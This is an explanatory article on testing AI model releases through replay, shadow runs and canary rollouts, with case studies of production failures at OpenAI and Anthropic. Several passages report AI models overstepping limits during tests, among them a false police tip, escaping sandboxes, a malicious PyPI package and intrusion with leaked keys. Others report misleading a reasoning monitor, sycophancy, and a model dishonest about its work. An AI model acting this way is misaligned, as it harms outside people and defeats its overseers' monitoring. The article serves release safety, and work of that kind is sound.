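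For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall, by the study's main measure, than a forecast of "no change", and it was closer in only 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories that changed by at least half, replay was closer in eight, though nobody can know before a release which categories those will be. But a forecast of no change would never block a release, so it can't serve as a gate however accurate it is on average.

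Replay can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it when they ran their search on replayed answers from before that release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, which was fairly common.

A company without recorded conversations can try public ones. Forecasts made from WildChat, a collection of volunteers' ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent private traffic. Few WildChat conversations would be about a late parcel, so the shop would probably learn more from old chats with its human support staff.

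### What a replay leaves out

Replaying a recorded conversation can't show how customers would react to a new answer. If the candidate replies "Yes, within 30 days", some customers will ask about sale items and others will post their jackets back, but the recording contains only what they wrote after the longer answer. The shop therefore can't use replay to find out whether short answers lead to more follow-up questions.

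Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. Anthropic is more sceptical about replaying long tasks, because a replay puts the candidate in the middle of work that another model began and samples only one step. When Anthropic replayed hacking incidents, Opus 5 always refused to continue from a critical point in Mythos 5's attack, but almost never refused to continue from one in an attack by an internal research model. A team with only one of those recordings would have badly misjudged Opus 5.

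Tools also complicate replays, because the data they return may have changed since the original conversation. Suppose a customer asked for a refund on Monday and received it. If the shop replays the message on Friday, the order lookup shows that the refund has been paid, so the candidate correctly declines to pay again and the grader marks it wrong. To prevent this, the shop has to restore or simulate Monday's order data.

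OpenAI tried simulation on about 120,000 recorded sessions of its employees using Codex. A second language model made up the result of each tool call. To make the results realistic, it had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool results, and read-only network services. The original session was useful partly because it included failures such as lost connections, and unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

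A judge model then received a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, where 50% is chance. But the judge was based on GPT-5.4, the same model that ran the simulation, and a stronger judge might pick the real one more often. The original session also helps less when the candidate acts very differently.

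Privacy rules and technical limits exclude some conversations. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used for improving models, and left out business customers, temporary chats and, for technical reasons, anything with an attached file. If the shop also excluded attachments, it would lose every chat in which a customer sent a photo of a cracked blender. Removing personal details can also make a case hard to understand, such as a question about a wrong delivery address that no longer includes the address.

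Even a large sample of conversations can miss rare failures. OpenAI found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 live answers from GPT-5.4. Assuming the search finds anything that appears at least ten times, this rules out new kinds that occur in more than about one answer in 35,000. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million, and the shop would need more than three months to collect ten million.

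### Shadow runs on live requests

A shadow run avoids stale data because the candidate answers copies of live requests while the order data is still current. Customers don't see its answers. Old recordings can mislead even when the assistant hasn't changed much. In OpenAI's study, the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of that.

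A shadow run can also use the production hardware under real load, so it reveals slow answers, crashes and badly formatted output that a quiet test server might not. If the shop copies 5% of its traffic, the candidate answers 5,000 conversations a day. A candidate that leaves out something important in one conversation in 200 would do so about 25 times a day, and no customer would be misled. Someone would still have to grade the pairs of answers to find those 25.

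The candidate must not pay a second refund or book a second courier. It can read the real order database, but a simulator has to intercept any change it tries to make. The simulator also has to record these changes, so that a candidate that "pays" a refund and then checks the order finds the refund paid.

Only the first answer in each conversation is a clean test, because the customer's second message responds to the current version's answer, which the candidate never gave. The shop can put the current version's answer into the candidate's history, which makes each later turn a one-step replay. Alternatively, it can leave the candidate's own answer there, but then the customer may seem to be replying to something else. The shop also needs permission to process the requests this way, particularly if the candidate uses a model from a different provider.

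### Tests that harm people outside them

Giving a test real websites and working tools makes it more realistic, but it also lets the model's mistakes reach real people. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while making up and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police website marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

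Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that used a software flaw to run commands on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data that required payment. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

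Hacking tests have done more damage. In September, Anthropic examined four incidents in which models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models had also reached real systems during safety tests. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on in its own tests of Mythos 5, and in nine of 43 runs the model's actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

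Such accidents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed an incident from January. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new safeguard that blocks an attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking based on actions seems wise, because monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack. The reasoning described everything as simulated, and the monitor treated that description as true.

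At the shop, a replayed conversation could cause a similar accident by refunding real money or sending a courier to a customer's door. An instruction in the prompt isn't enough to prevent this, because the people who write it can forget a case, as they did with the police form. The test needs a copy of the order data, a payment account that moves no money and a mail server that delivers nothing. Before each run, a script should try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it connects.

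These barriers also make the tests somewhat less realistic. If the fake payment service approves every refund, the shop won't find out what the candidate tells a customer when the real service declines one.

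## Canary rollouts

In a canary rollout, the shop gives the candidate version to a small share of its customers, compares their conversations with those of customers who still have the current version, and then widens the share or rolls back. The candidate is dealing with real customers and a real payment service, so it sometimes has to explain to a customer that a refund was declined.

Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe the system that makes this comparison for hundreds of thousands of changes a day at Google. They believe it has prevented hundreds of serious outages. Teams that don't use it have noticeably more serious outages, though this may be partly because careful teams are more likely to adopt it. Davidovich and Chamley (2019), in *Canary analysis*, report that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Both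 estimates are for ordinary software, where many faults cause crashes or error messages. GrowthBook, which sells software for running such comparisons, warns that an AI model can get worse while every measure on the dashboard looks healthy.

### Assigning customers to groups

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method from Uber that releases the new version to 1%, then 5%, 20% and 50% of users before releasing it to everyone. At each of these partial stages, a control group of the same size keeps the old version. Any remaining users also keep the old version but are left out of the comparison.

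A hash function assigns customers to groups by turning each customer's ID into a number that looks random but is always the same for that ID. Suppose the shop's numbers run from 0 to 99. At 1%, customers with number 0 get the candidate and those with number 99 are the control group. At 10%, the groups are 0–9 and 90–99, and at 50% they are 0–49 and 50–99. Nobody moves from one group to the other until the full release.

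If customers switched between versions, the shop couldn't tell which one had caused a complaint that arrived two days later. Some will switch anyway, for example by chatting from a phone without signing in. The shop should change the hash function's starting value for each new rollout, or the same 1% of customers will be the first to try every candidate.

Several conversations with one customer aren't independent, as with the reworded questions in a golden set. Zhao and colleagues found that ignoring this produced too many false alarms on Uber's data. Their remedy is to divide the users at random into R parts, ten in their test, and recalculate the measure with each part left out in turn. The spread of the results gives the variance:

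variance = (R − 1)/R × Σ (rate without part r − overall rate)²

With this correction, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

### Why last week's traffic is a poor baseline

Google advises against giving everyone the candidate and comparing this week with last week, although this is simpler, because time is one of the biggest causes of change in any measurement. A Monday release, for instance, may be compared with a weekend. If a courier goes on strike in the week of the shop's release, hand-offs to staff could rise from 10% to 12% whichever version customers have. A quiet week could hide a real rise of the same size. A control group measured during the same week would also reflect the effects of the strike.

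The control group should also be the same size as the candidate group at every stage. Suppose the two versions are equally good, and the shop compares the candidate with all the customers who don't have it. On an ordinary day, when the candidate serves 1% of customers, both versions hand over 10% of conversations. On a sale day, when it serves 50%, both hand over 14%.

| | Candidate | Everyone else |
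|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 of 1,000 | 9,900 of 99,000 |
| Sale day | 7,000 of 50,000 | 7,000 of 50,000 |
| Both days together | 13.9% | 11.3% |

The candidate looks 2.6 points worse only because most of its conversations took place on the difficult day. This is Simpson's paradox, and it is the reason Zhao and colleagues give for keeping the groups equal.

The team also has to record every measure separately for each version. In Google's example, a fault that breaks 20% of the new version's requests raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point when that version receives 5% of traffic. An errors-per-hour figure can also mislead, because in a half-hour canary it includes errors from before the canary began.

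### What live signals fail to show

| Signal | When it arrives | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and crashes | Seconds | A fluent answer that is wrong |
| Response time | Seconds | Whether the answer was any good |
| Repeated questions | Minutes | Customers who believe a wrong answer, or give up |
| Hand-offs to staff | Minutes | Whether the customer needed a person |
| Thumbs-down | Minutes to days | Mistakes that customers can't see, and the views of those who don't vote |
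| Graded samples of conversations | Hours | Faults too rare for the sample, or that the grader misses too |

Davidovič and Beyer found good health measures "surprisingly rare". The best ones stay steady while the service is healthy and change sharply when it isn't, and using a few of these works better than using everything a service can report. Hand-offs are only a moderately good measure by that standard, because their number can change whether a candidate improves or gets worse. The shop requires a manager's approval for refunds over £200, so a candidate that starts to obey this rule will hand over more conversations, while one that wrongly refuses to fetch a person will hand over fewer.

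Averages can hide harm even in a simple measure like response time. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) gives an example from Netflix, which measures how long a film takes to start after someone presses play. The average can stay the same while a few people wait much longer, and people who already have slow connections are the most likely to leave. Netflix's test therefore compares the full distribution of waiting times.

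A short canary usually collects too few thumbs-down votes to detect a change in their rate. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers vote and 20% of those votes are negative. To detect a rise to 25%, the shop would need about 860 votes in each group, or 43,000 conversations per group.

Grading is slower but can find wrong answers that customers haven't noticed. If the candidate leaves out something important in one conversation in 200, it will do so about 15 times in 3,000. A model grader that catches all 15 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 45 conversations, few enough for a person to read. The same person should also read the flagged conversations from the control group, without knowing which group any conversation came from.

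The comparison also fails if the grader prefers the candidate's style. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, simulated a grader that overrated new versions by 25 points when harmful ones were 10 points worse. Each simulated run tested ten updates, and a gate that trusted the grader accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. This was nearly inevitable because the grader's bias was larger than the harm. A gate that first estimated the bias from a separate sample accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 cases in each sample it rejected about a third of the good ones.

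### When customers approve of a bad answer

Customers vote on how an answer seems when they read it. A customer who is wrongly told that the sale jacket can be returned will probably be pleased, and will vote well before the shop refuses the refund.

Suppose a candidate gives in whenever someone demands a refund three times. Those customers vote thumbs-up, stop repeating themselves and don't ask for a person. Nearly every signal in the table improves, but the shop loses money on refunds it didn't owe. If the shop widens releases because customers approve of them, over many releases it will tend to select assistants that agree with people. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users, even though people who had tried it in a small live test seemed to like it.

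A measure based on the outcome is less likely to mislead. The shop can check each refund against its own rules in the order database and look up what happened to customers the assistant told to return an item. For advice that leaves no such record, graded samples matter more, and the grader should be given the returns policy but not the customer's vote.

### How many conversations a canary needs

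Say staff now take over 10% of conversations, and the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. For a single one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of conversations per group is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,000

A golden set with an 8% flip rate needed only about 1,230 cases to detect a two-point drop because both versions answered the same questions, so their results could be compared in pairs. In a canary, the two versions serve different customers, which rules out a paired comparison.

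Collecting 3,000 conversations takes three days at 1% of traffic and about seven hours at 10%. Either way, the fault causes about 60 extra hand-offs (2% of 3,000) before it is found.

Starting at 10% is riskier if the candidate is badly broken. If it failed every customer and the engineers took an hour to react, it would fail about 420 people at 10% and about 42 at 1%. A seven-hour canary can also miss the evening, when customers may ask different things. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet time may miss them. A three-day canary from Tuesday to Thursday would still miss the weekend.

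Rare faults take far more traffic to detect. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in 3,000 is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. After full release, it would happen ten times a day. The table shows what could be detected at each stage from that stage's data alone.

| Share with the candidate | Length | Conversations per group | Rise in hand-offs with an 80% chance of detection | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 failure appears |
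|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 3,000 | 2.0 points | 26% |
| 10% | 1 day | 10,000 | 1.1 points | 63% |
| 50% | 1 day | 50,000 | 0.5 points | 99% |

A failure can occur during a canary rollout without anyone noticing. One bad conversation in 10,000 has no visible effect on any rate, so the shop will learn of it only if a check tests for that particular failure or the customer complains.

### Looking at the results early

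Staff at the shop will look at the dashboard before the three days are up. Repeated checks raise the false-alarm rate, as they do with a golden set, and staff can check a dashboard far more often.

Lindon and colleagues saw Netflix's developers repeatedly check canary results using tests designed for a single look. They simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical, testing for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests at the 5% level raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 canaries, while the sequential test that Lindon and colleagues recommend raised none.

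An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one moment chosen in advance. As data arrive, the estimate wanders, and somebody who checks constantly will sooner or later catch it at a bad moment. Netflix's method uses wider margins, so that the chance of the interval ever missing the true value, at any moment, is at most 5%. Its test estimates, for every possible waiting time, the share of waits that were shorter. With n observations and an allowed error rate a, the margins around that share are:

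one look: √[ln(2/a) / 2n]

any number of looks: 0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/a)) / n]

The test raises an alarm when the margins of the two groups stop overlapping in at least one place. With 3,000 observations per group and the 5% split between the groups, the margin is 2.7 points for one look at the data and 5.2 points for any number of looks.

In two real canaries at Netflix, the test took 65 seconds to detect slower starts and 11 seconds to detect a fault that stopped films from playing. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. But Netflix gets far more of these events than the shop gets conversations. By the formula above, a rise in hand-offs from 10% to 12% would trigger this test only after about 80,000 conversations per group, or 80 days at 1% of traffic.

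For a simple rate such as hand-offs, Zhao and colleagues' sequential test fits better. It compares the two averages and ignores the rest of the distribution. By their formula, detecting the shop's two-point rise would take about 6,200 conversations per group, compared with about 3,800 for a two-sided test run only once. In return, the shop can stop early when the fault is serious. A rise in hand-offs from 10% to 20% would usually trigger an alarm within a few hundred conversations per group, which takes less than a day even with a 1% canary.

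As with a golden set, the lack of an alarm doesn't show that the candidate is safe. Zhao and colleagues therefore require enough data before the full release to have a good chance of detecting the smallest loss that matters. Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule, which ends the canary once the margins show that any difference is smaller than an agreed tolerance.

### When to widen the share

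The simplest schedule expands the rollout at fixed times unless there has been an alarm. It is easy to understand but doesn't adjust for how uncertain the results still are. Zhao and colleagues propose two alternatives. One makes the next stage large enough for the test to detect the smallest loss that matters. The other expands the rollout as fast as a stated limit on risk allows.

Suppose that after 3,000 conversations per group the candidate's hand-off rate is 0.5 points higher, with a standard error of 0.8 points. If the shop had no earlier reason to expect a rise or a fall, there is about a 10% chance that the true rise is more than 1.5 points. If the shop accepts a 10% risk of causing more than 500 extra hand-offs during the rollout, it can expose about 33,000 conversations (500/0.015) to the candidate. It has already used 3,000, so the next stage can have about 30,000, or 30% of a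 day's traffic.

Zhao and colleagues tried these schedules on data from a real rollout, with an added loss averaging 5%. Each schedule detected the loss in at least 97% of trials. The risk-based schedule took 44 hours on average, compared with 58 for the slower of two fixed schedules. The ranking could change with other settings, and the paper recommends starting with a fixed schedule, which is usually safe enough.

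Google suggests relying on the clearest signals, such as crashes and failed requests, while the canary is small, and adding subtler ones as it grows. It also strongly advises running one canary at a time. Uber runs several at once by assigning users to each independently. The shop should run one at a time, as Google advises, because two edits to one system prompt can affect each other.

### Stopping and rolling back

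The shop should write down its triggers before the first customer gets the candidate, and name someone who may stop the rollout without asking permission. Some triggers need no statistics:

- any refund to the wrong person, or above the limit without approval
- more than 2% of conversations ending in an error
- an alarm from the sequential test on hand-offs

The first two should stop the rollout automatically, at any hour. For the third, an engineer might pause the canary and read some conversations first, in case the extra hand-offs were ones the shop wanted.

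A trigger works only if people act on it. Google has had incidents in which a team ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. Davidovič and Beyer blame mistrust of complicated automation and recommend explaining each failure in plain language. Retrying a failed canary is a subtler way to ignore it. Google's system learns what is normal for each service, so if a team keeps retrying a dangerous release, the system eventually stops flagging the fault. Retrying is risky even without such learning. A test with 80% power passes a bad candidate 20% of the time, and with three attempts that candidate gets through about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

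Lonkar adds that the candidate must not change during the canary, because the version being observed would then no longer be the one that passed the earlier tests. This rules out fixing the prompt partway through and using agents that rewrite their own instructions.

Rolling back sends new conversations to the current version, but it doesn't undo what the candidate has already done, such as issuing a refund, dispatching a courier or sending an email. A conversation already under way may contain the candidate's promise to take back a sale jacket, and the current version will treat that promise as its own. If the candidate saved notes about customers in a new format, the current version may not be able to read them.

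Lonkar recommends preparing for this by saving a copy of the assistant's stored memory before the release and planning how to correct each kind of outside action, for example by cancelling a courier. Where no correction is possible, the shop has to limit what the candidate can do. Besides limiting its share of traffic, the shop can restrict which tools it uses, how many calls it makes, which data it reads and how much it spends. A small share of traffic may be the only limit needed for an assistant that just summarises documents, but one that changes records may need a person to approve each action.

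At 1% of traffic, the shop's candidate would handle about 50 refund conversations a day, few enough for staff to approve each refund. Staff will correct the candidate's mistakes, so the shop should record what the candidate proposed as well as what staff approved. Otherwise those mistakes won't appear in the refund data.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption* offers theory and simulation but no trial on a working agent. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested rollback on simulated robots whose skills went through six rounds of upgrades. When a new skill's behaviour drifted after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases. A shop's assistant differs from a simulated robot, but a failure rate of about one in five in a system built to roll back is a good reason to rehearse the procedure before it is needed.

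### Small groups and slow harm

About 500 of the shop's customers ask about sale returns each day, so a three-day canary at 1% will include about 15 of them. If the candidate misleads them as often as it did in the golden set, about three will get a wrong answer. That is 0.1% of the candidate's conversations, which is too small a share to show up in any overall rate.

Looking at sale-return conversations alone wouldn't help much either. Even if their failure rate jumped from 5% to 25%, the shop would need roughly 36 of them per group to detect the change, and collecting those at 1% of traffic takes over a week. The shop could instead grade every sale-return conversation in the canary and only a sample of the rest, but this works only for groups someone has thought to list. Customers who write in Polish or use a screen reader may be just as badly affected and not be on the list.

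Some harm takes longer to appear than any canary lasts. A customer posts the jacket back and learns two weeks later that there will be no refund. By then everyone has the candidate. If the shop recorded who was in each canary group, it can still compare the number of complaints from each over the following month. This works best for the groups from the 50% stage because they are large, though after full release the control group has the candidate too.

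The shop could keep a clean comparison by leaving 1% of customers on the old version for a month after the release. Those customers miss any improvement, the shop has to maintain two configurations, and the provider must still offer the old model.

Rates per conversation can also hide a gradual loss of trust. A customer who gives up on the assistant starts no more conversations, so the hand-off rate may even improve. Counting per assigned customer avoids this, because customers who stop using the assistant stay in the total.

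### When traffic shifts during the comparison

A simultaneous control group cancels out changes that affect both versions equally, but it doesn't protect the shop when both get worse. Suppose the courier redesigns its tracking page and the current version then fails 40% of tracking questions. A candidate that fails 38% would pass any relative test. Google's automated system only compares the canary with its control, so the shop also needs fixed limits, such as a maximum failure rate for tracking questions, as Google's guidance recommends.

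The two groups can also affect each other. If the candidate sends more people to staff, the queue grows for everyone, and customers in the control group start to complain about the wait. At 1% of traffic, a two-point rise in the hand-off rate adds 20 hand-offs to about 10,000 a day, which hardly matters. At 50% it adds 1,000, enough that the comparison will understate the harm.

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested canaries on data that kept changing. They used small models that make predictions about things like electricity prices and flight delays, and retrained them when the data seemed to have shifted. Each retrained model served 20% of the traffic until 300 of its predictions had known outcomes, then all of the traffic for another 600 such predictions. It could take over permanently only if it beat the old model by more than a modest threshold.

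When retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, adding a canary to a simple retraining policy lowered the overall benefit on 11 of 13 data streams and raised it on one. The canary rejected many new models that would have helped, up to 57 in a single run, while the old model kept making mistakes. Each stage also had to last long enough for the correct answers to arrive, which added to the delay. On some streams, the data changed again before the canary had finished.

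These results don't make canaries a poor choice for the shop, because an assistant's prompt doesn't usually go out of date within hours and a bad answer can do far more harm than a bad guess about a flight. But they do show that a cautious rollout has drawbacks. If a candidate corrects a mistake that affects 500 customers a day, a rollout with three days at 1%, one at 10% and one at 50% would still give about 2,200 customers the old wrong answer. If the returns policy changes at midnight, the current version will be wrong for everyone who asks about it, and the shop should shorten the stages or skip some.

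### Testing on customers

The people in a canary usually don't know about it and haven't agreed to take part. The usual defence is that the shop will release the candidate anyway, and a canary exposes far fewer people to its faults than an immediate release would. That is a good argument when the change has passed the earlier gates, but a poor one for using customers to find faults that a golden set could have found, or for trying out a version that the shop wouldn't otherwise release.

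Random assignment at least spreads the risk evenly. Releasing first in a small country, or to customers who spend little, would put the risk on people chosen because their complaints matter less to the company.

Using volunteers avoids much of the consent problem. The shop can invite customers to try new versions early, tell them what might go wrong and let them switch back easily. Volunteers tend to be patient and interested in the product, and they may reword a question that an ordinary customer would abandon. Staff are even less typical because they know the returns policy. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar gap when a company tests a feature in a few cities and then releases it everywhere.

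The shop can still make a fair comparison among its volunteers by giving the candidate to a random half of them. The result may not hold for other kinds of users, so the shop has to run a random canary afterward, but by then the volunteers may have found the worst faults. If an assistant's mistakes could injure someone, starting with supervised volunteers may be the only acceptable option.

The shop should record which version gave each answer, whoever takes part. If it rolls back because of the sale jackets, it can find the three or so customers the candidate misled and accept their returns.

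## Production failures that passed the gates

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three episodes in 2025 and 2026 in which bad releases passed gates much like the shop's. The episodes involved seven separate faults. The companies chose what to disclose, but their accounts are easier to believe because the companies included a good deal that was embarrassing.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

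OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people even when that was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

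The combined model then went through the usual checks. Results from offline tests of mathematics, programming, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions live, and they seemed to like it.

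None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good test results and released the update. Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake, because the company trusted the automated tests and the A/B test over the people who had used the model.

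A vague feeling is hard to act on, and a company that stopped for every one would release very little. But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and OpenAI had just trained the model to win those votes. Approval would probably have risen whether the answers had improved or only become more flattering.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late on Sunday night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours, so the fault lasted about five days. If OpenAI had paused the rollout at 10% for the weekend, far fewer people would have been exposed, but the problem might have taken longer to discover, since the users in the A/B test hadn't objected.

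### Whether the fix worked

A rollback restores the old version along with any faults it had. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced, but it hadn't tested that version for sycophancy before release either. Ten days after the rollback began, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) whether the rollback had fixed ChatGPT and what a sycophancy test would have shown. Even with a test, someone would still have had to decide whether a somewhat worse score outweighed a good A/B result.

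OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems, including deception and hallucination, block a launch. It said testers' impressions could be grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try updates early and said it would announce small updates. It hadn't announced this update because it expected few people to notice.

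OpenAI had mostly used its deception tests to track progress until September 2026, when a model's deception helped stop its release. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy but wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

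Blocking rules like these only work for behaviour that someone is looking for. OpenAI's first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised more ways to personalise ChatGPT. Training for one such feature, a choice of personalities, later caused a fault that no test flagged. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. OpenAI measured this only because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a researcher who had come across the word a few times asked to include it when OpenAI looked into the complaints.

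An earlier increase in how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins hadn't looked alarming, but the mentions rose again with GPT-5.4. A reward signal meant for the "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which made them nearly 80 times as common there as elsewhere. The habit also spread to answers without the personality. Staff noticed it immediately when they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but a habit of agreeing with people could spread from one personality to the rest in the same way.

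### Claude's serving faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, Claude users got worse answers although the models hadn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

The first failure began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for very long inputs, a feature Anthropic hadn't yet released. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server would probably get the same server for the next message. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

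The second fault was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Answers to English questions might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. An early notice from Anthropic, which Willison quotes, described 56.5 hours of lower quality from Opus 4.1 after a rollout of new serving software. The notice's dates match this fault, which affected Sonnet 4 for longer, until 2 September.

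The third fault was the hardest to diagnose. Before choosing the next token, the server sorts tokens by probability and discards the unlikely ones. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and the server sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and written a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround.

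But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Anthropic never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

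### Why the benchmarks and canary groups missed them

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements and spot checks, then releases them to a small canary group first. The benchmarks didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, the finished code can still pass its tests even if a stray Thai word appears halfway through a programming task. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

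A canary group would probably not have revealed the routing fault early on, when only 0.8% of requests were misrouted. If a misrouted request fails 30% of the time instead of 10%, that raises the overall failure rate only from 10% to 10.16%, and by the canary formula, detecting the increase would take about 440,000 conversations per group. With 16% misrouted, the rate rises to 13.2%, which takes about 1,240 conversations per group to detect.

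The fault became easy to measure on 29 August, when the load balancer changed, but not by comparing a canary with its control if both groups' requests passed through that same load balancer. Few people would expect a change to a load balancer to affect the quality of an answer.

The sorting fault could also easily go unnoticed on a test server, because whether it appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

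Users were reporting problems by early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late that month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't connect them with the load-balancing change. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

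Anthropic deployed a routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished rolling it out on its own platforms and Google's on 16 September. It was still rolling out the fix on Amazon's when it published the post-mortem. On 9 September, Anthropic described the routing fault to users in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), and listed it and another fault as resolved. Three days later, it added that the other fault had also affected Opus 3.

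Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems, and it has written tests that more reliably distinguish a working system from a broken one. Such tests can be much more sensitive than benchmarks. For example, a team could send the same text through the old and new serving software and compare the probabilities for the next token. This would reveal a missing top token even if the model still solved the task.

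### Complaints about Codex

OpenAI had a similar problem that autumn, when users complained that Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week in which a group of engineers did nothing but propose and test explanations. They found no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. Accuracy also fell each time Codex summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and people were using that feature more often. A sampling bug made some answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

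OpenAI moved all its staff to the setup that customers use. It also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) because each one was another difference to investigate.

OpenAI's investigators tested every version from 0.40 onwards and found no loss of quality, but they seem to have missed another regression. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, dates it to version 0.43.0, released on 1 October 2025, and links it to a security step that runs before the main program starts. The developer reported the cause in January 2026, with benchmarks and a way to reproduce it.

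### Claude Code in March and April 2026

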